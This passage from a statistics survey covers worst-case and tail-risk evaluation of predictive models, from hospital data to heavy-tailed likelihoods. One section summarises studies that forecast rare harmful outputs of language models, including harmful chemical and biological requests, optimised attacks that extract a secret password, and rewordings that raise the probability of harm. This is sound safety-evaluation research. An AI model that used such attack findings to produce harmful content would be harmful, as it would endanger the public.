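| Worst case | | 9.1 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

C has the lower worst-case MSE, by 0.2, because only the noisy environment determines that measure. But D has a much lower worst-case excess error, because C makes a large avoidable error in the quiet environment.

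Subtracting the noise variance doesn't change a ranking by average error, because the average noise variance is the same for both models and cancels when we compare them. The average MSE is 6.05 for C and 5.20 for D, and the average excess error is 1.05 for C and 0.20 for D, so the difference is 0.85 either way. Subtracting the noise can change a ranking by the maximum because it can change which environment is the worst.

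Excess error is the better measure for choosing between models, but it can't show whether a model is good enough to use, because a patient in the noisy environment is affected by the whole error of 9.3, including the part no model could avoid.

The noise variance is usually unknown. Test data give the MSE directly, but separating it into noise and excess error requires mₑ(x). Repeated outcomes at the same x would reveal the noise, but the same x seldom occurs twice when there are many input variables. An evaluator can instead train a strong reference model on data from the environment itself and use the model's error as the floor. This tends to underestimate the excess error, because the model's true MSE can't be below the real floor, and it needs plenty of data from an environment that the evaluator may have barely sampled. Any error in the floor changes the estimated excess error by the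 same amount. If an evaluator estimated the noise variance of the noisy environment at less than 7.3 instead of 9, C would again have the lower worst-case excess error.

The floor also depends on what information the ideal model is given. When the gauge reads 4 too high, a model given the offset could subtract it and reach an MSE of 0.2, so the excess error there is 0.8 for Model A and 10.24 for Model B. A model without information about which gauges are faulty can't reach that floor in every environment.

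One easily measured substitute is the variance of Y. Arjovsky describes a form of robust training that subtracts a baseline, which can be this variance, from each environment's error before taking the maximum. With that baseline, the method maximises the smallest amount of variance explained in any environment. In the example, if the predictable part of Y has variance 4 in both environments, this criterion selects D, as excess error does. But if the predictable part has variance 4 in the quiet environment and 1 in the noisy one, the criterion selects C, because C explains at least 0.9 in each environment and D explains only 0.7 in the noisy one. The variance of Y includes both the noise and the part a model could predict, so subtracting it corrects for differences in noise only if the predictable part has the same variance in every environment.

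### Selecting models for intensive care

Hospital data show how much these differences matter. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. Its models predicted the logarithms of blood lactate 4 hours ahead and of creatinine (a marker of kidney function) 24 hours ahead. They also predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours.

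The researchers tested on each of six core databases with models trained on the other five. They used the remaining three only for testing because their patients or records differed most. One came from Chicago-area hospitals and had sparser records, one came from a Chinese children's hospital, and one came from a Chinese hospital and covered only patients with suspected infections.

Their method, anchor regression, adds a penalty to ordinary least squares. Write rᵢ for the error on patient i, r̄ₑ for the mean error in environment e, and nₑ for the number of observations there. The method minimises

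Σₑ [Σᵢ rᵢ² + (κ − 1) · nₑ · r̄ₑ²]

where κ is at least 1 and sets the strength of the penalty (the paper calls it γ). At κ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Larger values penalise a model that predicts systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another. In theory, the linear version minimises the worst-case error over new environments whose shifts resemble those between the training environments but are larger, by an amount that grows with κ. Londschien and colleagues also built a version from decision trees, which doesn't have this guarantee.

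For creatinine, the tree version with κ above 1 lowered the MSE by around 1% in four of the target databases and around 3% in the children's hospital. The linear version lowered it by around 1% to 3% in three databases. For kidney injury, the tree version improved a measure of how well the model ranks rare events by about 1% in some databases and 4% in the children's hospital. The gains varied by task and hospital, and achieving them requires a suitable κ, which someone must choose without data from the new hospital.

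The MSE varied between hospitals by much more than the penalty changed it, and the largest errors didn't necessarily occur where the shift was largest. This contradicts the theory behind the penalty, which implies equal noise in all environments, in which case the hospital with the largest error would also have the largest shift.

To compare hospitals despite this, Londschien and colleagues measured how many patients from the target hospital a model trained only on local data needed to match each imported model. This avoids estimating the noise floor, because both models predict for the same hospital, but it requires data from that hospital. In MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, the penalty seemed to improve the tree version only slightly, but matching the penalized version took about twice as many local patients as matching the unpenalized one. The children's hospital had the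 largest percentage gain, but fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the imported models there, and the gain looked relatively small when measured in patients. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method helps most in the most unfamiliar hospitals. Their results broadly support this, but the size of the benefit depends on whether it is measured as a percentage or in patients.

The same problem affected their choice of κ. They left out one core database at a time and chose the κ with the lowest average out-of-distribution error, measured by MSE for the two blood values and by negative log-likelihood for the two yes-or-no outcomes. They acknowledge that selecting by the worst database would better fit the method's purpose, but say the databases are hard to compare because their noise levels differ. Averaging avoids this problem because the noise cancels. The selected κ was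 typically between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unfamiliar ones.

### Between the average and the maximum

Even with equal noise, the maximum can be too strict because it counts an improbable environment as much as a common one. If the gauge's offset could be any number, every linear predictor that gave its reading any nonzero weight would have an unbounded worst-case MSE. An evaluator would have to reject a useful gauge because of an offset that might never occur.

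Eastwood and colleagues therefore treat environments as random draws from a distribution Q and replace the maximum with a quantile. The α-quantile of the risk is the smallest threshold that the model's error stays within in at least a share α of environments:

q(α) = inf { t : Pr[R(e) ≤ t] ≥ α }, with e drawn from Q

At α = 1, q(α) is the worst-case error, apart from environments that have probability zero, and at α = 0.5 it is the median. Quantile risk minimisation trains a model to minimise q(α). Since the distribution of environments, Q, is unknown, the EQRM algorithm fits a smooth curve to the errors in the training environments and minimises the α-quantile of that curve. The curve extends beyond the largest training error, so the algorithm allows for test environments worse than any in training.

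They tested it on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which each camera location is an environment, with 243 locations for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the average loss per location, where lower is better:

| Training method | Mean over locations | 90% quantile | Worst location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
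| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest 90% quantile in the table, and training for the 99% quantile gave the lowest maximum. Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst test location. Quantile training also gave better averages than ERM, which is surprising because ERM optimizes the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 locations may be too few to represent the training distribution, or that the test locations are harder than random draws from it.

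On the molecules, EQRM with α = 0.99 reduced the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean rose only from 0.051 to 0.053. But ERM's 99% quantile was already 0.49, and EQRM lowered it only to 0.46. Most of the apparent improvement is therefore in the most extreme 1% of a set of very small environments.

α can be interpreted as a probability only if the training and test environments are independent draws from the same Q. The researchers admit that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. Estimating a high quantile also takes many environments, so they didn't compare quantiles on five other image collections, which had only four or six environments each.

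A quantile also ignores how large the errors are in the environments beyond it. With one faulty gauge among 20, Model B's 95% quantile is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the faulty gauge caused an error of a million. A quantile is therefore unsuitable where a rare failure is irreversible.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) does include the size of the worst errors, by averaging over the worst fraction a. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the formula for a loss ℓ as

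CVaR(a) = inf over η of { η + (1/a) · E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

The best η is a threshold that separates the worst fraction a from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which that fraction exceeds η. The result is the ordinary average at a = 1 and approaches the worst case as a approaches 0, so a runs in the opposite direction to α. For the MSEs of the 20 gauge environments with a = 10%, the formula gives η = 0.2 and a CVaR of 0.2 + 0.512/0.1 = 5.32 for Model B. Model A's CVaR is 1 for every a, and Model B's is higher for any a below 64%.

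Duchi and Namkoong apply the CVaR to single points instead of environments. It is then the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share a of the data, and nobody has to label the groups in advance. But label noise affects the result again, because the worst subpopulation can consist of the points with the largest random errors. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, even a model that predicts the true mean everywhere has an MSE of about 4.4 on its worst tenth of points.

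Protecting the worst fraction doesn't always raise the average loss. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the relation is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise both the average and the tail losses. The two goals conflict when one model can't fit the whole population. In one of their simulations, the effect of an input changes in the 5% of cases where its value is highest. Training with related measures that emphasise large losses lowered the 90th-percentile loss and slightly raised the average.

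Loukas and colleagues limit the worst case by excluding test distributions that concentrate on too few inputs. They measure how widely a distribution q spreads over the possible inputs by its entropy H(q), which is highest for the uniform distribution u. Their distributionally diverse risk is the largest average error over all sufficiently spread-out distributions:

largest E[ℓ(x)] with x drawn from q, over all q with H(q) ≥ H(u) − g

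With g = 0, only the uniform distribution qualifies, and as g grows the measure approaches the worst-point error. A distribution that is uniform over a tenth of the input space has g = log 10, or about 2.3. If a classifier can reach the same error rate (below one half) on any training distribution, training on the uniform distribution provably gives the best guarantee for this risk.

The entropy condition can be much stricter than CVaR. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the input space. Its CVaR at a = 10% under the uniform distribution is its error rate on the worst tenth of that space, which is 10%. But the entropy condition with g = log 10 allows a test distribution that puts about 64% of its probability on the inputs the classifier gets wrong and spreads the rest evenly, which raises the error rate to about 64%. The upper bound that Loukas and colleagues prove is 65% in this case,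 so it is almost exact.

Their theorem about uniform training does not account for finite data or for the tendency of particular models to learn some patterns more easily than others. The definition also requires a known, bounded set of inputs. It assumes that each input has one correct output, so it does not apply to the noisy environments that make the maximum hard to interpret in hospitals.

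## How much of the worst case can a finite test set show?

The largest error in a test depends on both the model and the number of test points. As the test grows, the average error settles down, but the largest error can only stay the same or rise, because each new point is another chance of a larger error.

### The maximum grows with the test

Suppose the errors at n test points are independent, and let F(x) be the probability that one squared error is at most x. All n squared errors are at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, so the median of the largest one is the x at which F(x)ⁿ = ½. The table gives this median for Gaussian errors and for errors from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. Both distributions are scaled to variance 1, so the expected MSE is 1 everywhere in the table.

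| Test points | Median largest squared error, Gaussian | Median largest squared error, Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 334 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.6 | 7,210 |

Increasing the number of test points a hundredfold adds between 8 and 9 to the largest squared error when the errors are Gaussian, but multiplies it by about 22 with the Student-t errors. The probability that a Student-t error here exceeds x in size falls as x⁻³, so the probability that its square exceeds x falls as x^(−3/2), and the largest of n squares therefore grows as n^(2/3).

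The largest errors on two test sets are comparable only if the sets are the same size. If a model with Gaussian errors of variance 1 is tested on a million points, its largest squared error has a median of 24.6. For a model with variance 2 tested on 100 points, the median is 14.6, so the better model looks worse. An evaluator can instead draw random subsets of the larger set, each the size of the smaller one, and compare their largest errors with the smaller set's. The minimum log-likelihood over points has the same problem, because adding points can lower it but never raise it.

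Worst-case MSE also rises as environments are added, though more slowly. Suppose a model has Gaussian errors and a true MSE of 1 in every environment, with 50 test points in each. The median worst-case MSE is 1.39 with 20 environments and 1.62 with 200. With 1,000 points in each of 20 environments, it is 1.08. Part of any reported worst case is therefore sampling noise, and environments with few points contribute most of that noise.

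### Rare cases and unsampled environments

A test can miss failures because they are rare in the conditions it covers, or because it doesn't cover the conditions in which they occur. If 5% of river gauges are faulty, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no faulty ones. An evaluator who finds none can say, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of gauges are faulty. A larger sample with no faulty gauges would lower that figure.

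But if all the sites use gauges from one manufacturer and the model will later run on gauges from another, testing at more sites of the same kind won't show how large the error could be on the new gauges. Statistical methods can partly make up for rare cases missing from the test set, but estimating the worst case in unsampled environments requires an assumption about how their conditions may differ. Quantiles over environments avoid that assumption only by treating the new environments as random draws from the same population as the tested ones.

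### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory uses the shape of the observed tail to estimate levels beyond the largest observation. A common version starts with a threshold u and keeps the k losses, out of n, that exceed it. The evaluator then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, which are the amounts by which those losses exceed u:

Pr(loss − u > z, given loss > u) = (1 + ξz/b)^(−1/ξ)

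Here b sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of the loss. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential exp(−z/b), and if ξ is negative the losses have an upper limit. The fit is useful because, for most standard distributions, the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises. The last step is to extrapolate. The level that a new loss exceeds with probability 1/m is

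x(m) = u + (b/ξ) · [(mk/n)^ξ − 1]

For large m, this grows as m^ξ. The squared Student-t errors above have ξ = 2/3, which gives the growth rate in the table.

A low threshold brings in ordinary losses that don't follow the tail formula, and a high one leaves few excesses to fit. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to ξ. In a sample of 10,000 of the Student-t errors, the largest 100 squares are those above about 11.4. With ξ = 2/3 and b = 7.6, the formula gives a one-in-a-million level of about 5,300, close to the true 5,650. But the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ from these k = 100 excesses has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.17. With b unchanged, lowering ξ by one standard error to 0.50 gives a level of about 1,500, and raising it by one to 0.83 gives about 20,000.

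A fitted tail can give a better estimate than the raw maximum, even without extrapolating beyond the sample. *Challenges in Implementing Worst-Case Analysis* (Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries, 2018), a Bank of Canada staff working paper, examines how to estimate the loss that a share exceeds on one day in n, given n days of returns. The obvious estimate is the largest loss in the sample. For a power tail, this estimate is on average Γ(1 − ξ) times the correct level, where Γ is the gamma function, so it overstates the risk. For the squared Student-t errors, the factor is Γ(1/3), or about 2.7, and the variance of the maximum is infinite.

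Their alternative estimates ξ from the t largest losses with the Hill estimator, a simpler method than the generalised Pareto fit that works only for power tails. It then multiplies the t-th largest loss by t^ξ. This estimate is biased too. Their formulas give the following biases for Student-t returns when t is about 7, the value at which the fitted estimate is most biased:

| Degrees of freedom | Bias of the sample's worst loss | Bias of the fitted estimate |
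|---|---|---|
| 3 | +35% | +21% |
| 5 | +16% | +16% |
| 10 | +7% | +12% |

The fitted estimate is less biased only when the tail is heavy enough. The paper puts this threshold at around 5 degrees of freedom in one place and 6 in another, and the threshold depends on t. The fitted estimate also has lower variance, so for very heavy tails it is better in both bias and variance.

Danielsson and colleagues checked the pattern on several hundred US shares with 4,030 days of returns each. On average, the fitted loss was smaller than the worst observed loss for shares with the heaviest tails and larger for the others. The change came where 1/ξ is a little above 3. This agrees with the predicted difference between the two estimates, but it can't show which was closer to the truth, because the true one-in-4,030 level for a real share is unknown.

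### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, since they test on thousands of queries and then serve billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the small set to the large one. They worked with the probability p that a given query produces a harmful output, which can be measured even if no harmful output has appeared yet. Each query gets a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assumed that in the upper tail

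log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + c

The method fits a and c to the ten highest scores, then forecasts the score of the worst query among n as the score at which the share is 1/n. This fixes the generalised Pareto shape parameter ξ at 0 for the scores instead of estimating it, so the method fails if the true shape is different.

Their main test used machine-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Usually p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, against 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor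 of ten of the actual value. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the baseline underestimated it 72% of the time.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling whole answers and checking them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and there were at most a thousand times as many deployment queries as evaluation queries.

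In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out when this forecast is too high and when it is too low. They split its error into several parts. One comes from fitting a line to a few top-ranked scores, and in almost any realistic set-up it makes the forecast too high, which is the safer mistake. Another comes from curvature, since the logarithm in the formula above may not be linear. Tails lighter than exponential push the forecast up further, while heavier ones pull it down. The dangerous part arises when the queries are a mixture and the evaluation set happens to contain none of a rare, high-risk kind.

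In a simulated grid world, an agent must reach a goal without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the tasks have layouts full of traps. An evaluation set of 100 tasks has an 86% chance of containing none of these layouts, while a deployment of 2,000 tasks contains about three on average. A line fitted to the easy tasks gives no information about the trap-filled ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum then changed the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned it to reduce the forecasting error and blocked any update that would do so by making a task riskier. They tried this on a small language model told to keep a password secret, where the rare queries were optimised attacks. On passwords not used in training, this fine-tuning reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst query about 60-fold, while training directly against leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. In the grid world, the two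 kinds of training reduced the error about equally (14-fold and 15-fold) until the researchers also recalibrated the forecasts, which raised the reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold. Both experiments are small and artificial. The training data also included the rare kind of failure, so the results don't show that the method would help with a kind the developer has never seen.

A forecast also needs accurate values of p, which can be tiny for a well-trained model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

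They used importance sampling to avoid drawing so many answers. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the alteration makes 100 times as likely counts as a hundredth of an answer. Importance sampling gave estimates that matched those from plain sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm. Some of its estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check against 10,000 plain samples.

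The model Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 0.19 for the worst of 25 small, harmless-looking rewordings. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most τ, the highest probability of harm among n new queries exceeds τ with probability 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, by the same argument as for the largest squared error. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 rewordings and predicted the risk on the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, with 25 per request, so almost every request has rewordings in both parts. The forecast was therefore tested on new wordings but on hardly any new subjects.

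*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts lead a model to produce extremely long or repetitive answers, without access to the model's weights. The method starts with random prompts, keeps the worst fraction, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. The estimated probability of the extreme behaviour is the product of the fractions kept and the share of final prompts that reach the target. If three rounds each keep a tenth and half of the final prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations.

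The random prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when the researchers built it from a different model. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities should be used to compare models under fixed conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The calculation partly accounts for the rare cases that a finite test set misses, but only for that one distribution of prompts and not for those of real users.

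### A limit that needs no tail model

All the extrapolations above can fail if the tail has the wrong shape. Hult, Zachariah and Stoice (2022), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, give a limit that assumes no shape at all. It requires n calibration points that are exchangeable with the future data, meaning that shuffling the old and new points together wouldn't change their joint distribution. A new loss is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. To limit the probability of a larger loss to r, the evaluator sorts the calibration losses from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

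⌈(n + 1)(1 − r)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration points and r = 5%, this is the 95th smallest loss.

The same reasoning gives limits for a batch of future losses. In an example with California house prices and 150 calibration points, the average error was about $35,000, while the limit for a single new error at r = 10% was close to $80,000. With 90% confidence, at least 80% of the next 30 errors would be below $70,000. That limit fell to $60,000 for a very large number of future predictions, because the share of large errors varies less in a big batch.

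Because the method assumes so little, it can't give a useful limit above the largest calibration loss. If r is below 1/(n + 1), the limit is the highest loss possible, which is usually infinite for squared error or negative log-likelihood. With 150 points, the method therefore can't usefully bound the loss for events rarer than about 1 in 151. An evaluator needs 299 points to be 95% confident that the largest calibration loss exceeds 99% of all future losses, and 2,995 points to be equally confident that it exceeds 99.9% of them.

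The training data can come from any distribution, so the diagnostic works under distribution shift if the calibration data come from the new environment. It therefore cannot be used for an environment that nobody has sampled. Hult and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to data from a cubic relation and drew 30 calibration points from the original inputs and 30 from shifted ones. The limit at r = 5% was nearly twice as high for the shifted inputs.

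### Bounding the loss where nobody has sampled the outcomes

Sometimes an evaluator has inputs from a new environment but no outcomes. The standard remedy is to reweight the old data so that their features occur as often as in the new data, and then recompute the average loss. This works only if the features include everything relevant that has changed. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, bound the error from whatever is missing, such as facts about the writer of a text or details that the model's numerical representation of the text has lost. In slightly simplified notation,

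worst-case expected loss = reweighted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · S · V

S measures how badly the observed features predict the loss, and V is the root mean square of the weights. The evaluator can estimate both from data. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in the loss the omitted variables would explain, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how strongly these two effects are correlated. The evaluator can't estimate these three without outcomes from the new environment, and so has to choose them.

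In the gauge example, suppose one in 20 gauges is faulty in the old data and one in five in the new, and nobody records which. Model B's MSE is 0.712 in the old data and 0.2 + 10.24/5, or 2.25, in the new. If the evaluator adjusts for no features, S is 2.34 and V is 1. The correct values of the other three are ρ = 1, C_Y = 0.95 and C_D = 0.69, and the formula gives 0.712 + 1.536 = 2.25, which matches the MSE in the new data. But getting C_D = 0.69 requires knowing that faults have become four times as common, which the evaluator doesn't know.

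The bound also assumes that the expected loss, given all variables including the omitted ones, is the same in both environments, and that every kind of case in the new environment also occurs in the old one. If the old data contained no faulty gauges, no weighting could make the data representative of a place that has some, and the bound wouldn't apply. "Worst case" here means the least favourable distribution that the chosen parameters allow. The bound limits the average loss under that distribution, but not the loss at a single point.

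Lin and colleagues applied the bound to GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, using an established set of problems as the old data and altered versions of them as the new. The ordinary reweighted estimate was too optimistic, especially when the alterations changed the logic of a problem instead of just its numbers. They then raised the product ρ · C_Y · C_D until the bound reached the true performance. The resulting value measures how strong the omitted variables were, but finding it requires the answers from the new data, so it doesn't show that the bound would have predicted the result.

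To choose the parameters without those answers, they suggest hiding some known features, measuring the effect, and assuming that the unknown variables are about as strong. When the bound is used for training, this choice affects how well the model performs. Performance in the new environment was best with a product of about 0.8 for rating sentences as positive or negative, and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. In both tasks, larger values eventually made the model worse.

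## Why does log-likelihood have a heavy tail under distribution shift?

The Gaussian NLL is ½ log(2πσ²) + ½r², where r = (y − μ)/σ is the standardised residual. Very large values come almost entirely from ½r², because the log term changes only slowly with σ.

### The tail when the model is right

If the predictive distribution is right, r is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and r² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Then ½r² has a mean of ½ and a variance of ½, and for large t

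Pr(½r² > t) ≈ e^(−t)/√(πt)

This is an exponential tail. Each further nat is nearly three times rarer than the last.

Under distribution shift, σ may no longer match the size of the errors. In the gauge example, Model B's MSE rises from 0.2 to 10.44 where the gauge reads 4 too high. If the model still predicts σ² = 0.2 there, the expected ½r² is 10.44/0.4, or 26.1, instead of 0.5.

A heavy tail arises when the ratio of actual to predicted error varies between points and is enormous at a few of them. A uniform increase in error raises the average but doesn't make the tail heavy. If Gaussian errors are k times as large as σ implies at every point, ½r² is k² times as large as before, and its tail falls roughly as e^(−t/k²), which is slower but still exponential.

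### The tail index and the sample mean

The usual model for such residuals is the Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, for which the probability that |r| exceeds x falls as x^(−ν). Since ½r² exceeds t exactly when |r| exceeds √(2t),

Pr(½r² > t) ≈ C · t^(−ν/2)

for large t, where C is a constant. The exponent ν/2 is called the tail index. The mean of ½r² is the area under this probability as t runs from 0 to infinity, and the area is finite only if ν/2 is above 1. The mean of its square is the area under 2t times the probability, which is finite only if ν/2 is above 2. The expected Gaussian NLL is therefore infinite for ν ≤ 2, and its variance is infinite for ν ≤ 4.

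The table compares residuals from a correct Gaussian forecast with Student-t residuals, scaled to the same variance of 1:

| ½r² exceeds | Gaussian residuals | Student-t residuals, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1 point in 640 | 1 in 84 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 129,000 | 1 in 220 |
| 50 nats | 1 in 7 × 10²² | 1 in 2,400 |
| 500 nats | less than 1 in 10²¹⁸ | 1 in 75,000 |

The expected ½r² is 0.5 in both columns, so the expected NLL is the same in both if σ is the same. But the variance of the NLL is 0.5 in the first column and infinite in the second.

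When ν is above 4, the average NLL over n test points estimates the expected NLL with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. When ν is between 2 and 4, the average still converges to the expected NLL, but its typical error shrinks only as n^(−(1−2/ν)). At ν = 3 this is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many points instead of four. The average is also usually too low, because most test sets contain none of the rare, huge values that contribute to the expectation. The usual standard error is unreliable in this range because the variance is infinite.

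For ν ≤ 2, the NLL has no finite expected value, and its average keeps growing as the test set gets larger. At ν = 1, the average grows in proportion to the test set size n, so a test set ten times as large typically has an average NLL about ten times as high. Such an average describes only the test set it was computed on and depends mostly on that set's largest residual.

Real outcomes have limits, so the true expectation is normally finite, but it can depend heavily on where the tail ends. For example, if ν = 1, the expected ½r² is about 318 when no residual can exceed 1,000, and about 3,180 when the limit is 10,000. We can't tell which limit applies from a test whose largest residual is 200.

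### Heavy tails from Gaussian errors

The errors themselves don't have to be heavy-tailed. Suppose that the error at each point is Gaussian with true variance s², while the model predicts σ². For a given ratio v = s²/σ², the residual r is Gaussian with variance v, which we can write as r = Z√v with Z a standard Gaussian variable. If 1/v varies between points like a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom divided by ν, then

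r = Z / √(χ²_ν / ν)

which is the definition of a Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom.

For example, a model might estimate the noise variance at each point by averaging the squared errors at three nearby training points. If those errors are independent and Gaussian with the same variance as the new error, the ratio of estimated to true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, divided by three. The standardized residuals then follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, even though every error is Gaussian. The predicted variance is less than a hundredth of the true variance at about one point in 730, and such points produce the tail.

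More generally, if the probability that v exceeds x falls as x^(−a), the tail index of ½r² is also a. Distribution shift can produce this pattern because some test points are much further from the training data than others, so their errors grow by different factors while σ may hardly change. If v takes only a few values, as when every faulty gauge has the same offset, the far tail is again light. A finite test set may still look heavy-tailed, with most values of ½r² near 0.5 and a few near 26.

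### Overconfidence under shift

This explanation requires that predicted uncertainty grows more slowly than error under shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large comparison, found that every classification method tested gave worse uncertainty estimates as the shift grew. Good calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) on unshifted data usually didn't carry over to shifted data.

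Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) give more direct evidence for regression in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The most severe tests used conditions absent from training, such as older concrete, hotter weather or a new engine fault. Depending on the method, mean RMSE rose from 4.4–6.1% of the outcome's range to 18–39%. For the 11 methods that always return an interval, the share of outcomes inside the 95% prediction interval fell to between 40% and 75%.

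Methods based on decision trees show why. Once an input passes the last value at which a tree splits it, the tree's prediction and interval stop changing, even though the outcome continues to change. When tree methods were trained on buildings whose window area was up to 25% of the floor area and tested on buildings at 40%, their intervals contained only 2% to 4% of the outcomes.

Deep ensembles, which combine several networks trained from different random starts, produced wider intervals where their errors were larger. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65. But the intervals widened too little and contained only 60% of outcomes.

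Gaussian processes are a partial exception, because their σ grows with distance from the training data. On a dataset about ship engines, one version's prediction intervals contained every outcome but were twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Log-likelihood penalises such vagueness mildly. If errors become ten times as large, the expected NLL rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats, when σ grows with them, compared with 49.5 nats when σ stays the same. But Gaussian processes weren't reliably cautious, since the tuned version's intervals covered only 48% of the outcomes in the buildings test.

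The growth in error also varied greatly. Lawal and colleagues report that the median RMSE rose 1.4-fold for power-plant output and 70-fold for the resistance of yacht hulls. If σ had stayed the same, the mean squared residual would have doubled in the first case and risen about 4,900-fold in the second. A test that pools such different environments can have a very long tail even if the residuals within each one are Gaussian. However, the coverage figures don't establish the tail index, because they measure how often outcomes fall outside the interval, not how far outside.

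In classification, the equivalent failure is a confident wrong answer. A model that gives 0.999 to the wrong class leaves at most 0.001 for the right one, so its loss is at least 6.9 nats. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that can decline to answer when their confidence is low, using corrupted photographs and cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, declining to answer removed mistakes less effectively. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same with models for satellite images. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but under severe shift the gain disappeared, and discarding them made the most overconfident models less accurate.

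### Heavy tails in chemistry and materials data

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, measured the tails of real residuals in nine published test sets. Each set has between 2,040 and 13,885 predictions of chemical and physical properties, and each prediction has an uncertainty that the original researchers had already recalibrated. Pernot fitted the squared standardised residuals with the distribution they would have if the residuals were Student-t.

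The fitted ν ranged from 0.85 to 20.2. It was below 4 for four of the nine sets and below 2 for one of those four. If the fits hold in the far tail, the Gaussian NLL has infinite variance on all four sets and an infinite mean on the one with ν below 2. That set's mean squared residual was still 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.15), close to the 1 expected of a calibrated model. Pernot considers the set too heavy-tailed for a firm conclusion about its calibration, and the fitted distribution also described its errors poorly.

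He obtained those intervals by bootstrapping, or recomputing the average on many random resamples of the same data. To check the method, he simulated sets of 5,000 residuals whose true mean square was 1. For light tails, about 95% of the intervals contained that value, as they should. The intervals became unreliable once ν fell below about 6, and at ν = 2.1 only 65% contained it. They were too narrow because a resample can't include an extreme value that the original sample missed. The problem appears even above ν = 4, where the squared residuals have finite variance, because 5,000 points are too few for their average to be approximately normally distributed.

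Pernot also examined 33 sets of materials data. In one set of 5,905 predictions of elastic properties, five outlying errors raise the mean squared residual to about 820, where each residual is divided by its predicted standard deviation. These five errors therefore add about 410 nats to the average Gaussian NLL, and their root mean square must be about 980 predicted standard deviations. The bootstrap interval was so wide that the set still passed the calibration test.

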